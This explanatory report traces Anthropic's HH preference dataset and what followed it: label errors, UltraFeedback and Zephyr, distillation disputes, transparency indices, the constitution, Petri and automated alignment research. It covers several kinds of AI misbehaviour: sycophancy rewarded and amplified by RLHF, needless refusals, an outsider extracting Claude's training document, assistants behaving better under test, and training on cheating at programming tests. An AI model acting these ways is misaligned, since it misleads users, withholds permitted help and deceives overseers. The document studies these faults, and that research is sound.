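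### HH beside other datasets

Many projects trained usable models on HH, even though a quarter of its labels may be wrong. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested how much wrong labels matter by adding more of them. They reversed a random share of the labels in HH and three other datasets, then trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on the data. With 30% of labels reversed, the models trained on HH still reached 79% to 93% of their best accuracy, depending on the model.

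Random errors in preference data mostly cancel out. They push a reward model's predictions towards 50%, but the better response usually still gets the higher score. Errors in a consistent direction, such as a habit of preferring longer answers, do not cancel out, so a modest bias can do more damage than many careless mistakes.

The extra errors generally hurt models trained on HH more than those trained on UltraFeedback, which kept between 93% and 95% of their best accuracy. The HH models' predictions also moved towards 50% sooner. Shen and colleagues took this as a sign that HH had more errors to begin with. Its paired responses are also much more alike than UltraFeedback's, since they came from the same family of Anthropic models. Surprisingly, when the researchers trained on only the less similar pairs, the smallest reward model often improved, but the larger ones hardly changed.

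They also compared the datasets on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. HH was the best of the four for judging reasoning, although its workers had mostly held everyday conversations. SafeRLHF was the best for safety, and 10,000 examples from it did better than 140,000 from HH, so by 2024 developers had a better source of free safety data than Anthropic's.

### What the labels reward

Several researchers have asked what kind of behaviour HH encourages. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 items from HH by hand into seven categories of values. The search for practical information accounted for 37% and general knowledge for 31%, while justice and rights were least common at 3%. The researchers worried that models trained on HH would learn too little about the rarer values.

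But their own figures suggest that the labels do not favour one value over another. When they extended the analysis to all of HH with a trained classifier, justice and rights made up 1.76% of both the chosen and the rejected conversations. The shares for information and knowledge were also nearly identical. The percentages show what people talked about with the assistant, but they are little help in predicting what a reward model would learn to prefer.

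The best-known finding about what HH rewards comes from Anthropic itself. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy, the tendency to seek a user's approval by telling them what they want to hear. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted the model

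P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Here φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if response B does and 0 if neither does, and α is how much that feature counts. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, almost as many as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model. It therefore captured most of what a reward model could learn from the labels.

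Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted the workers' choices. The workers also tended to prefer truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The analysis could test only the 23 features that the researchers thought to include. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds such features automatically.

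Because the data were public, researchers at Meta, a competitor, could check Anthropic's result. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) objected that agreeing with someone is often the right thing to do. They had a language model grade 18,060 examples from HH on how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The chosen response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5% of the examples, less in 24.9%, and equally in the rest.

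That leaves a gap of 10.6 percentage points in favour of agreement. The gap was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, and only 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on the answers of competing models, the gap for such invalid claims was 23.4 points. HH's workers were evidently less inclined than Arena's voters to reward bad agreement, but they still favoured agreement on contested moral questions, by 14.7 points.

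The two studies are compatible. HH rewards agreement, but much of that agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model may still learn the wrong lesson from a dataset full of users who are right, namely that agreeing with users is rewarded.

A small preference in the data can also have a large effect after training, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues in a formal analysis. Suppose that agreeing with the user raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Under the sigmoid function, this is a reward gap of 0.24. With a drift penalty β of 0.1, the optimal solution to the RLHF objective would multiply the odds of the agreeable response by e^(0.24/0.1), or about 11. Real training stops well short of this solution, and other rewarded features may counteract the effect. When Sharma and colleagues optimized responses with the reward model for Claude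 2, a later Anthropic assistant, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

### Whether the faults spread

HH spread widely. In 2024 Obi and colleagues counted at least 109,200 downloads and more than 156 models trained on it. Chehbouni and colleagues later found more than 200 models and more than 1,000 citations. The 200 figure comes from Hugging Face's list of models that name the dataset, so it misses projects that used a renamed copy or never published their model there. The download and citation counts include many people who never trained a model.

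Chehbouni and colleagues also read 100 of the papers citing Anthropic's work that Google Scholar ranked most relevant. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used HH to test methods of learning from preferences or cited the paper as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness or an alignment tax. Bai and colleagues had presented the trade-off as a limitation of their data, but the later papers tended to treat it as an unavoidable consequence of making models safe. This is a harmful effect of HH's popularity, because researchers who think needless refusals are unavoidable have little reason to look for mistakes in the data.

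There is less evidence that the faults spread to other companies' assistants. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini also refused many of XSTest's safe prompts, and the auditors mention an earlier study of Llama 2-Chat that found more needless refusals for some demographic groups than for others. Training on HH could explain both results, but both companies also used other safety data, and any developer that rewards refusals may end up with too many of them. Separating these causes would require training the same large model with and without HH, which neither company has reported doing.

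Annotators of BeaverTails, a safety dataset made with Anthropic's data, judged 45% of the preferred responses harmful, about the same share as in Anthropic's HH dataset. But they also marked each response as safe or unsafe, so developers can remove the harmful ones, which HH's labels don't allow. Unhelpful responses were much less common among the harmless ones in BeaverTails than in HH. Chehbouni and colleagues used a classifier that rated 19% of them unhelpful, compared with 79% in HH, where they labeled responses by hand. The classifier made many mistakes, but probably not enough to explain so large a difference.

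The faults have also affected research that did not produce an assistant. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still describes HH as a standard benchmark and randomly samples its test examples from HH's test data, where Google found wrong labels. Researchers could avoid some of these faults because Wang and colleagues had already published a copy of HH that includes the strength of each preference, along with a set of test pairs that GPT-4 had cleaned.

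## Model-written labels and copied outputs as substitutes

By late 2023, developers could get preference pairs without paying people or accepting the faults in HH. GPT-4 could compare responses for a tiny fraction of what people charged. Other developers skipped comparisons and trained on a stronger model's responses, which is known as distillation. Both methods reduced the need for Anthropic's data. In 2026, Anthropic publicly accused seven Chinese developers of copying Claude through distillation.

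### How a model labels a dataset

Having a model write the labels was the central idea of Constitutional AI, and Lambert credits that paper with starting the wider field of AI feedback. Anthropic had used it only for harmlessness. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, applied it to the general quality of responses. They thought open-source developers had rarely trained on preferences mainly because they lacked data, and they built a large public dataset in four steps:

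1. They took 63,967 prompts from six public collections. Some came from ShareGPT, where people had posted their conversations with ChatGPT, and others tested whether a model would repeat popular misconceptions. None came from HH.
2. For each prompt they picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write a response. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models, so that no single writing style would always go with good answers.
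3. GPT-4 read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had a written standard for each score and had to explain its reasons.
4. They averaged the four scores and paired up responses to the same prompt, treating the one with the higher average as the chosen response.

One prompt asks when to take vitamin D supplements. For instruction-following, GPT-4 gave a 3 to a brief rule of thumb from Falcon, an open model. It gave its own answer a 4, marking it down for lack of detail, and gave a 5 to a long list of guidelines from Llama 2-Chat.

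Four responses can form six pairs, which would make about 384,000 pairs in all. The finished dataset has 340,025, about twice as many as HH, presumably because the researchers dropped ties. Its responses are also longer, averaging 305 tokens, compared with 95 in HH's helpfulness data.

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs $1 or more and a label from a leading model costs less than a cent. At those prices, comparing all of UltraFeedback's pairs would cost at least $340,000 with human labelers and less than $3,400 with a model. The actual cost in 2023 would have been different because GPT-4 was expensive then and scored four responses at a time. But the gap is so wide that, as Lambert observes, it allowed a whole population of people to experiment with RLHF who could not afford to before.

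### How good the labels are

Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of responses. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. (The judges could also call a tie, so guessing would give 33%, and these figures are not comparable with the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and workers.)

A second test shows more directly how useful HH still was. The researchers trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three human-labelled collections, including 118,263 helpfulness comparisons from HH. Without training on HH, the first model agreed with the choices of Anthropic's workers 66.7% of the time. OpenAssistant's reward model, which was trained on HH, agreed 67.6% of the time. Adding the human-labelled collections to UltraFeedback raised agreement to 71.0%.

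On WebGPT, an OpenAI dataset that neither version of the reward model had trained on, accuracy was 65.1% without the human labels and 65.2% with them. The labels evidently helped the model predict the preferences of the people who had written them, but hardly improved its accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons. Cui and colleagues had added HH mainly for its multi-turn conversations, since UltraFeedback's have only one exchange.

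Model judges also have faults. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 compare its ordinary answers with answers it wrote when told to be detailed, relevant and logical. The instruction raised the answers' win rate from 50% to 70%. But answers repeated three times or padded with loosely related material lost more often than they won. The judge apparently rewards the amount of information in an answer, including information the user may not need.

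UltraFeedback is also of little use for safety. Cui and colleagues deliberately added no safety conversations, and warned that assistants trained on their data might still produce toxic responses when provoked. *Helpful or Safe?* points out a further problem with a popular version of the dataset, which reduces the four scores to one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. If the more helpful response is also the less safe one, the label has to favour either helpfulness or safety, and the developer can't tell from the data which it favours.

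Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while a model's labels are consistent but biased. Consistent errors do not cancel out in training, so a dataset with fewer wrong labels than HH can still train a model to behave worse.

### Zephyr

Tunstall, Beeching, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used UltraFeedback to build an assistant without any human labelling. They worked on a Hugging Face team whose name stood for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy". They first trained Mistral 7B, an open base model, on about 200,000 conversations that GPT-3.5 had written. Then they applied DPO to UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, because always using the worst response would have made the comparisons too easy. Each training run typically took two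 to four hours on 16 A100s.

The table compares the resulting assistant with others on two tests. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores responses out of 10. AlpacaEval measures how often a model judge prefers an assistant's responses to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Assistant | Parameters | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 70 billion | 6.86 | 92.7% |
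| Vicuna | 33 billion | 7.12 | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | not public | 7.94 | 89.4% |
| Claude 2 | not public | 8.06 | 91.4% |
| GPT-4 | not public | 8.99 | 95.3% |

Zephyr did about as well as Llama 2-Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained on more than a million human comparisons. But a good part of Zephyr's success came from its base model rather than the labels, because Mistral's own assistant, built on the same base model, had already scored 6.84 on MT-Bench. Zephyr may also have learned to give answers that GPT-4 in particular rates highly, since GPT-4 wrote its training labels and then graded the test. Hu and colleagues found a similar distortion in Tülu 2, a later family of open assistants. DPO improved these models, but the improvement looked larger when the judge compared answers of different lengths.

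Tunstall and colleagues also reported that Zephyr was much worse than the commercial assistants at mathematics and coding, and that they had not considered safety. Preference labels did not replace supervised training either. When the researchers applied DPO directly to the base model, the resulting model performed terribly.

### HH in the datasets that followed

Some later datasets kept Anthropic's prompts but discarded its workers' choices. Nectar, from a group at Berkeley, has seven responses to each prompt, ranked by GPT-4. Each set of seven forms 21 pairs, and *RED* (2024) reports 3.8 million pairs in total, so Nectar must have roughly 180,000 prompts. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) says the prompts came from HH, UltraFeedback and several other sources. Developers who train on Nectar therefore use some prompts that Anthropic's workers wrote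 in 2021 or 2022, with GPT-4's rankings of the responses.

The UltraFeedback dataset contains no HH data, but Cui and colleagues used HH pairs with their original labels to help train the reward model they released alongside it. Anyone who trained an assistant with that reward model therefore relied partly on the judgments of Anthropic's workers.

Human labellers are still part of the process. For its recent Nemotron models, NVIDIA combined model feedback with human comparisons from the labelling company Scale AI, according to Lambert. This work draws on NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, including *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset for training reward models. Open projects such as the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 have continued to use DPO. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first, but expects that larger operations will probably add human labels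 eventually. Companies often regard their private human data as a major advantage over competitors, which suggests that they don't consider a model's labels equally good.

### Copying the responses

Training on UltraFeedback is a form of distillation. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes it as learning from more capable models rather than from human feedback. The simplest kind of distillation, however, uses no comparisons. In early 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA on instructions and responses written by an OpenAI model. Vicuna followed, trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT.

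These assistants seemed remarkably good for their cost. But later in 2023, a study by Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitating a stronger model copies its style more than its ability. This result fits earlier signs that assistant training mostly makes a base model's existing abilities easier to use. Raters can still mistake imitation for ability, because a fluent, confident and well-organized answer looks right to someone who does not check it.

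Zephyr's results partly support this conclusion. Distillation brought it close to GPT-3.5 in conversation but left it far behind in mathematics and coding, where style matters less. The conclusion is less secure now because developers distil differently.

In ordinary distillation the student trains only on text the teacher wrote, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes. One badly chosen word can lead to a situation unlike anything in its training, where another mistake is more likely. In a classic analysis that Lambert cites, the total loss can grow with the square of the response's length, though he treats this as an analogy for language models rather than a guarantee. On-policy distillation has the student write the response, and the teacher then rates every token in it. One version uses the signal

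log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token).

Suppose the student wrote a token to which it had given a probability of 0.1, and the teacher would have given it 0.4. The signal is log 4, or about 1.4, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities were reversed, the signal would be −1.4 and training would make the token less likely. The student gets a correction for every token instead of a single score at the end. Lambert now counts this method among the core methods of assistant training. It requires the teacher's probabilities, so a company that can only read a rival's text can't use it in this form.

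Such a company can still collect the rival's step-by-step reasoning, which contains more of the ability than a finished answer does. The *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) cites Anthropic's own experiments, in which distillation substantially improved reasoning, coding and software tool use with fewer exchanges than competitors had allegedly collected from Claude. Anthropic has an interest in presenting distillation as a serious threat, but the alleged scale of the copying suggests its competitors also think distillation works.

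### Anthropic's accusations in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). The September report gave new figures and named three more companies.

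| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
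| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| SenseTime | not accused | no figure |

The periods differ in length, and Alibaba's June and September figures overlap, so the numbers can't simply be added or ranked. They also measure traffic, not how much the companies' models learned from it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers its answers, and that only part of this Moonshot traffic is known to have been saved. It attributes the campaigns to the companies with "high confidence", citing network addresses, account records and other evidence that outsiders mostly cannot check.

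Anthropic says its competitors used Claude to evaluate responses as well as to produce responses they could copy. By its account, DeepSeek, which has published influential reinforcement-learning methods of its own, used Claude as a reward model by having it grade responses against set criteria. Anthropic also reports that Zhipu used Claude to judge its models' outputs and filter training data, and that Xiaomi had it assess the quality of answers. If these accounts are right, Claude did roughly the same work for Anthropic's competitors that paid workers had done for Anthropic in 2022.

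A developer may not need an account to obtain Claude's outputs. Uren describes a market in which resellers give Chinese customers access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price. The resellers make up part of the difference by selling records of their customers' conversations as training data. Most of the customers are students, programmers and other ordinary users, which is one reason Uren doubts that the US government can do much about this market.

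The best-documented response to the June accusation against Alibaba came from someone outside the company. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when China's state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. SenseTime was among the companies Anthropic accused three months later.

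Tian's point about the industry is correct, and Anthropic itself calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". It objects to the fraud and the lack of permission. Some American coverage was also sceptical of Anthropic's position. Fortune (2026) set the February accusation beside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

### Permission to copy

Four years before the dispute, Anthropic had released responses from its own models as part of HH. MosaicML and IBM distilled Anthropic's models by training assistants to imitate those responses. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) notes that HH carries the MIT licence. Both companies therefore had permission, because the licence lets anyone, including competitors, use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice.

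Access to a commercial model comes with stricter conditions. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, and Anthropic says the Chinese developers broke its terms. Its objection is consistent with its release of HH, which was a fixed collection of fairly short responses from models of 2021 and 2022. The disputed exchanges came from some of the best models Anthropic sold in 2026, and the total alleged against Alibaba is more than 900 times the number of training pairs in HH.

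Datasets labelled by commercial models fall between these cases. UltraFeedback also carries the MIT licence, although GPT-4 wrote its labels and some of its responses. Terms of service are an agreement between a company and its customers, so someone who only downloads a dataset may never have accepted them. But a permissive licence on the dataset may not settle whether those terms restrict its use. MosaicML chose HH in 2023 partly to avoid such restrictions. HH's clear licensing remained an advantage for cautious businesses after better data became available.

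### Assistants without published human data

Zephyr shows that a small team can build a competent assistant without using HH or any other published human preferences, but not that human judgments are unnecessary. Its developers relied on models that other companies had already trained on human preferences. OpenAI had used RLHF to train GPT-4, so GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback derive indirectly from comparisons that OpenAI paid for and kept private. Some responses in the dataset came from Llama 2-Chat, whose reward models were trained partly on HH.

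That also limits how far back the argument applies. When Anthropic released HH in April 2022, nobody outside OpenAI could have used GPT-4 to label data, and UltraFeedback didn't appear until a year and a half later. HH could have helped small developers most during that interval. After that, keeping its helpfulness comparisons private would have denied very few people a capable assistant.

Anthropic's harmlessness data was harder to replace with model-written labels and copied outputs, because these mostly taught helpfulness. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to models distilled from it without permission, and neither UltraFeedback nor Zephyr was designed for safety. A developer who wants a cautious assistant has to find other data, and one good free source, SafeRLHF, still depends on human labels. Anthropic's methods have also lasted better than its comparison data.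 Cui and colleagues no longer needed Anthropic's workers to build UltraFeedback, but they did extend a technique that Anthropic had published.

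## What developers publish and withhold since 2023

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers hoped that releasing alignment data would become standard practice, but most leading developers reveal little about their training data. Anthropic itself appears not to have released another preference dataset for training assistants, though it still publishes training methods, software for testing models and the written rules for Claude.

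### Anthropic's policy of March 2023

In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company divided its research into three areas:

- Capabilities: making models better at tasks in general. Anthropic generally does not publish this work, because it does not want to speed up AI progress.
- Alignment capabilities: finding new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. RLHF and Constitutional AI are examples.
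- Alignment science: finding out whether models really are aligned, for instance by red-teaming them or studying their internal workings.

The document also explains why Anthropic delayed releasing Claude. The company trained the first version in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research, because it was wary of demonstrating advanced capabilities even without publishing how they worked. By March 2023 it had begun deploying Claude, saying the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed, though it gave no figures.

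In spring 2022, Anthropic published its RLHF paper and the first HH comparisons. Competitors could therefore read how to train a helpful assistant well before they could try Anthropic's own. Anthropic classes the finished assistant as a demonstration of capabilities and the training method as alignment work, which allows it to publish the method before releasing the assistant. But a competitor building an assistant would have found the method at least as useful as the demonstration.

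### Where RLHF belongs

Anthropic acknowledged that alignment-capabilities techniques are often "pragmatically useful and economically valuable", but it stated no rule for publishing them. Its definitions of capabilities research and alignment capabilities also overlap. The first includes improving a reinforcement-learning algorithm and the second includes inventing an algorithm that makes models more harmless, so a more stable version of PPO developed to train a harmless assistant would fit both.

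Anthropic gave three reasons for counting RLHF as safety research. The first is that later safety methods, such as Constitutional AI, built on it. The second is that it makes models more honest and easier to correct, so they can help with alignment research. The third is that other developers may invest more in alignment if it makes models more valuable. Only the third reason depends on other companies learning about the results.

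In a set of notes titled *Anthropic*, Matuschak objected that the company never discussed whether other labs would pay attention to its published safety work. Other labs did pay attention to its work on RLHF. Meta, for example, credited Anthropic for some of the methods behind Llama 2. However, these methods also helped Meta build a better product, so the example is weak evidence about whether companies would adopt safety work that costs them money.

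Classifying each release may be more useful than classifying each method. Anthropic collected the harmlessness prompts and helpfulness comparisons in HH for the same RLHF project, but other companies mostly used the prompts to build filters and used the comparisons to train assistants.

Anthropic has continued to publish alignment-capabilities research. For example, its alignment blog describes inoculation prompting, which adds requests for bad behaviour to training prompts. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating at programming tests, with prompts that asked it to cheat, and the model did not learn to cheat in general.

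### OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek

OpenAI published its *GPT-4 Technical Report* about a week after Anthropic's document. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld details of the model's size, hardware, dataset construction and training method. It did disclose that it had used RLHF, and it described one safety technique, in which a GPT-4 classifier rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A year earlier, OpenAI had described InstructGPT's training at length, but it kept the preference data private both times.

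Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and a detailed account of how it was trained, but not the more than one million comparisons of responses that Meta's own labelers had made. Outsiders therefore couldn't check which of Llama 2-Chat's responses the labelers had preferred.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the training method for R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and a program checked whether each final answer was right. The algorithm then compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

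advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If the model writes four answers and only one is right, that answer scores 1 and the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and becomes more likely, while each wrong answer gets about −0.6 and becomes less likely. On a mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

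This part of the training needed no human preferences, and DeepSeek published the method. It also released R1's weights under the MIT licence. DeepSeek used preference pairs to make the finished R1 helpful and harmless, but kept them private along with the rest of its training data. Anthropic had released similar data in 2022, but under its 2023 policy it would have classed DeepSeek's method as capabilities research and generally kept it private.

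### Measuring disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 100 yes-or-no questions to score 13 companies on what they had disclosed about their leading models and how people use them. The table shows the percentage of available points that some of the companies earned in three areas.

| Developer | How it acquired its data | Properties of the data | Rules for the model's behaviour |
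|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 75% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 75% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 75% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 67% |

Anthropic disclosed a lot about how it wants Claude to behave but little about the data it trains Claude on. The questions about data include where companies get new human-written data, what instructions the workers receive, how much they earn, and whether any third party has direct access to the data. Anthropic answered most of these questions for its preference data in 2021 and 2022, but by 2025 it earned only three of the 34 points available for everything that goes into building a model.

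Meta and DeepSeek release model weights but disclose little about their data. Meta's total score fell by 29 points in a year, to roughly half its previous level.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two years are not directly comparable. Of the 100 questions in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues made some of the others stricter. Still, some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

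Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic did not submit one, so the researchers gathered its public information. Microsoft and NVIDIA declined to take part. NVIDIA's absence matters here because it is one of the few large companies that still release preference data, such as its HelpSteer datasets.

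Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. But IBM earned every point available in this area, so a company can disclose this information if it wants to. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value such information more than consumers do, and it probably has less to lose from disclosure than the companies with the strongest models.

### No successor to HH

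Anthropic says its researchers still develop datasets for training Claude. The datasets it has published since 2022 are mostly for evaluating models or studying how people use them, and none seems to be a successor to HH. Anthropic may have released a small set of preference pairs with a paper, but researchers who wanted its human comparisons in 2026 were still using those from 2022, despite their faults.

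A new release of preference data would also hurt Anthropic competitively more than the first one did. Preference pairs contain complete responses, so competitors could use pairs written by a current Claude model directly for distillation. Anthropic has instead released the following, each useful to outsiders in a different way.

| Release | Date | Main use to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Petri, an auditing tool | October 2025 | Testing an assistant |
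| Claude's constitution | January 2026 | Building an assistant, and judging whether Claude behaves as intended |
| Usage data from a pilot with three research groups | 2026 | Studying how people use Claude |
| Software for automated alignment research | August 2026 | Improving an existing assistant |

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published the constitution after an outsider had found much of it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document describing its values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, the first author of the 2021 assistant paper, confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Anthropic released the full text on 21 January 2026, which it may have intended to do anyway.

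Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) runs to more than 35,000 tokens and carries a CC0 licence, which lets anyone use it for any purpose without permission. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and responses and to rank possible responses. The company has published the constitution but not the training data Claude makes from it. It said it aimed to release more materials for training and evaluation.

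In 2022 Anthropic published its principles and a step-by-step procedure for using them. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) applied the method to open models, so outsiders can use it. They would need to adapt it somewhat for the new constitution, because the 2022 procedure draws one short principle at random, while the new document explains at length how Claude should weigh competing considerations.

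Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, generated text from Anthropic's constitution and used it to train small add-ons for language models. Lowet was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Kurzeja was independent. The training included no harmful requests, yet the add-ons made models better at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards, especially in long conversations.

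Subtracting the effect of a similar add-on trained on control text strengthened the defence further, presumably because it removed changes unrelated to the constitution. A developer can also turn the add-on up or down while the model is running. Turning it up makes the model more resistant but less willing to answer harmless requests, the same trade-off developers had met when training on HH.

### Petri

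Petri tests assistants from any developer. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a behaviour to look for, such as deception. An auditor model invents a scenario and talks to the assistant, and another model judges the conversation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and mentions that the UK government's AI Security Institute had used the tool.

Assistants may behave better when they recognize a test, so a later add-on to Petri runs the tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the assistant would have in real use, according to Anthropic. The company has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, as Mitchell (2026) reported in May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. The handover gives outsiders some protection against a developer controlling the test it uses on its own models, though Anthropic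 designed the original version.

### Usage data

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study how people use Claude: a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Each group chose its own questions and analysed roughly 250,000 conversations through Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool, Insights.

The groups were fairly independent, but Anthropic's team made the final decision on what data to share, and Anthropic reviewed the groups' drafts for accuracy about the tool and the data. Anthropic says it asked for some corrections to descriptions of the method and left the conclusions to the researchers. It then released the same outputs the groups had received.

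These outputs are aggregate results. Anthropic could publish whole red-team conversations in 2022 because the workers were not customers. The newer data are better evidence of how people use an assistant, but they contain no conversations for a developer to train on. The same is true of the usage statistics in Anthropic's Economic Index, which anyone can now explore by asking Claude questions.

### Claude as an alignment researcher

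The software Anthropic released in August 2026 helps developers more directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude devise alignment training for other organizations' models. They chose five small open models, from Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Allen Institute, and ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, checked the scores and tried again.

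Three to five tests measured each fault. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Claude had to maximize the geometric mean of these fractions, so neglecting one test lowered the score sharply. If a method closed 0.8 of the gap on two tests but only 0.1 on a third, the ordinary average would be 0.57 and the geometric mean would be 0.4.

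The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. All ten improved results on a test that Claude had not seen, and they generally still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the proposals of 28 human safety researchers. That comparison favours Claude, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the scores, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

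Anthropic's summary says that the methods did not degrade the models' capabilities, but in the full report, scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the tests were too small to distinguish such drops from chance.

In a second experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet's best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen and colleagues contrast those 2,400 examples with about 300,000 preference pairs for the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 and over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. The comparison is rather generous to Sonnet's solution, since the early Opus model had already learned from some alignment data and the other two projects were training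 general assistants.

Sonnet's goal in this experiment was to improve the model's Petri score. A testing tool can therefore also help with training, but a good test result is weaker evidence that a model is safe once a developer has trained the model to do well on that test.

Anthropic called Sonnet's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training. If this refers to the number of examples, the normal procedure uses more than 30 million. HH, the preference dataset Anthropic published, has about 162,000 comparisons, so on that reading it would be much smaller than the data Anthropic now uses and keeps private.

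The released software lets other developers run the same kind of search on their own models. Running five copies of Claude for 48 hours would cost just under $1,000 at the original rate of $4 an hour per copy, plus the cost of the GPUs. The software has to start from a working assistant, so it won't turn a base model into one. It also depends on methods that other people have published. For power-seeking, for example, 95% of Claude's methods used preference optimization, mostly DPO.

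### The shared dataset that Anthropic proposed

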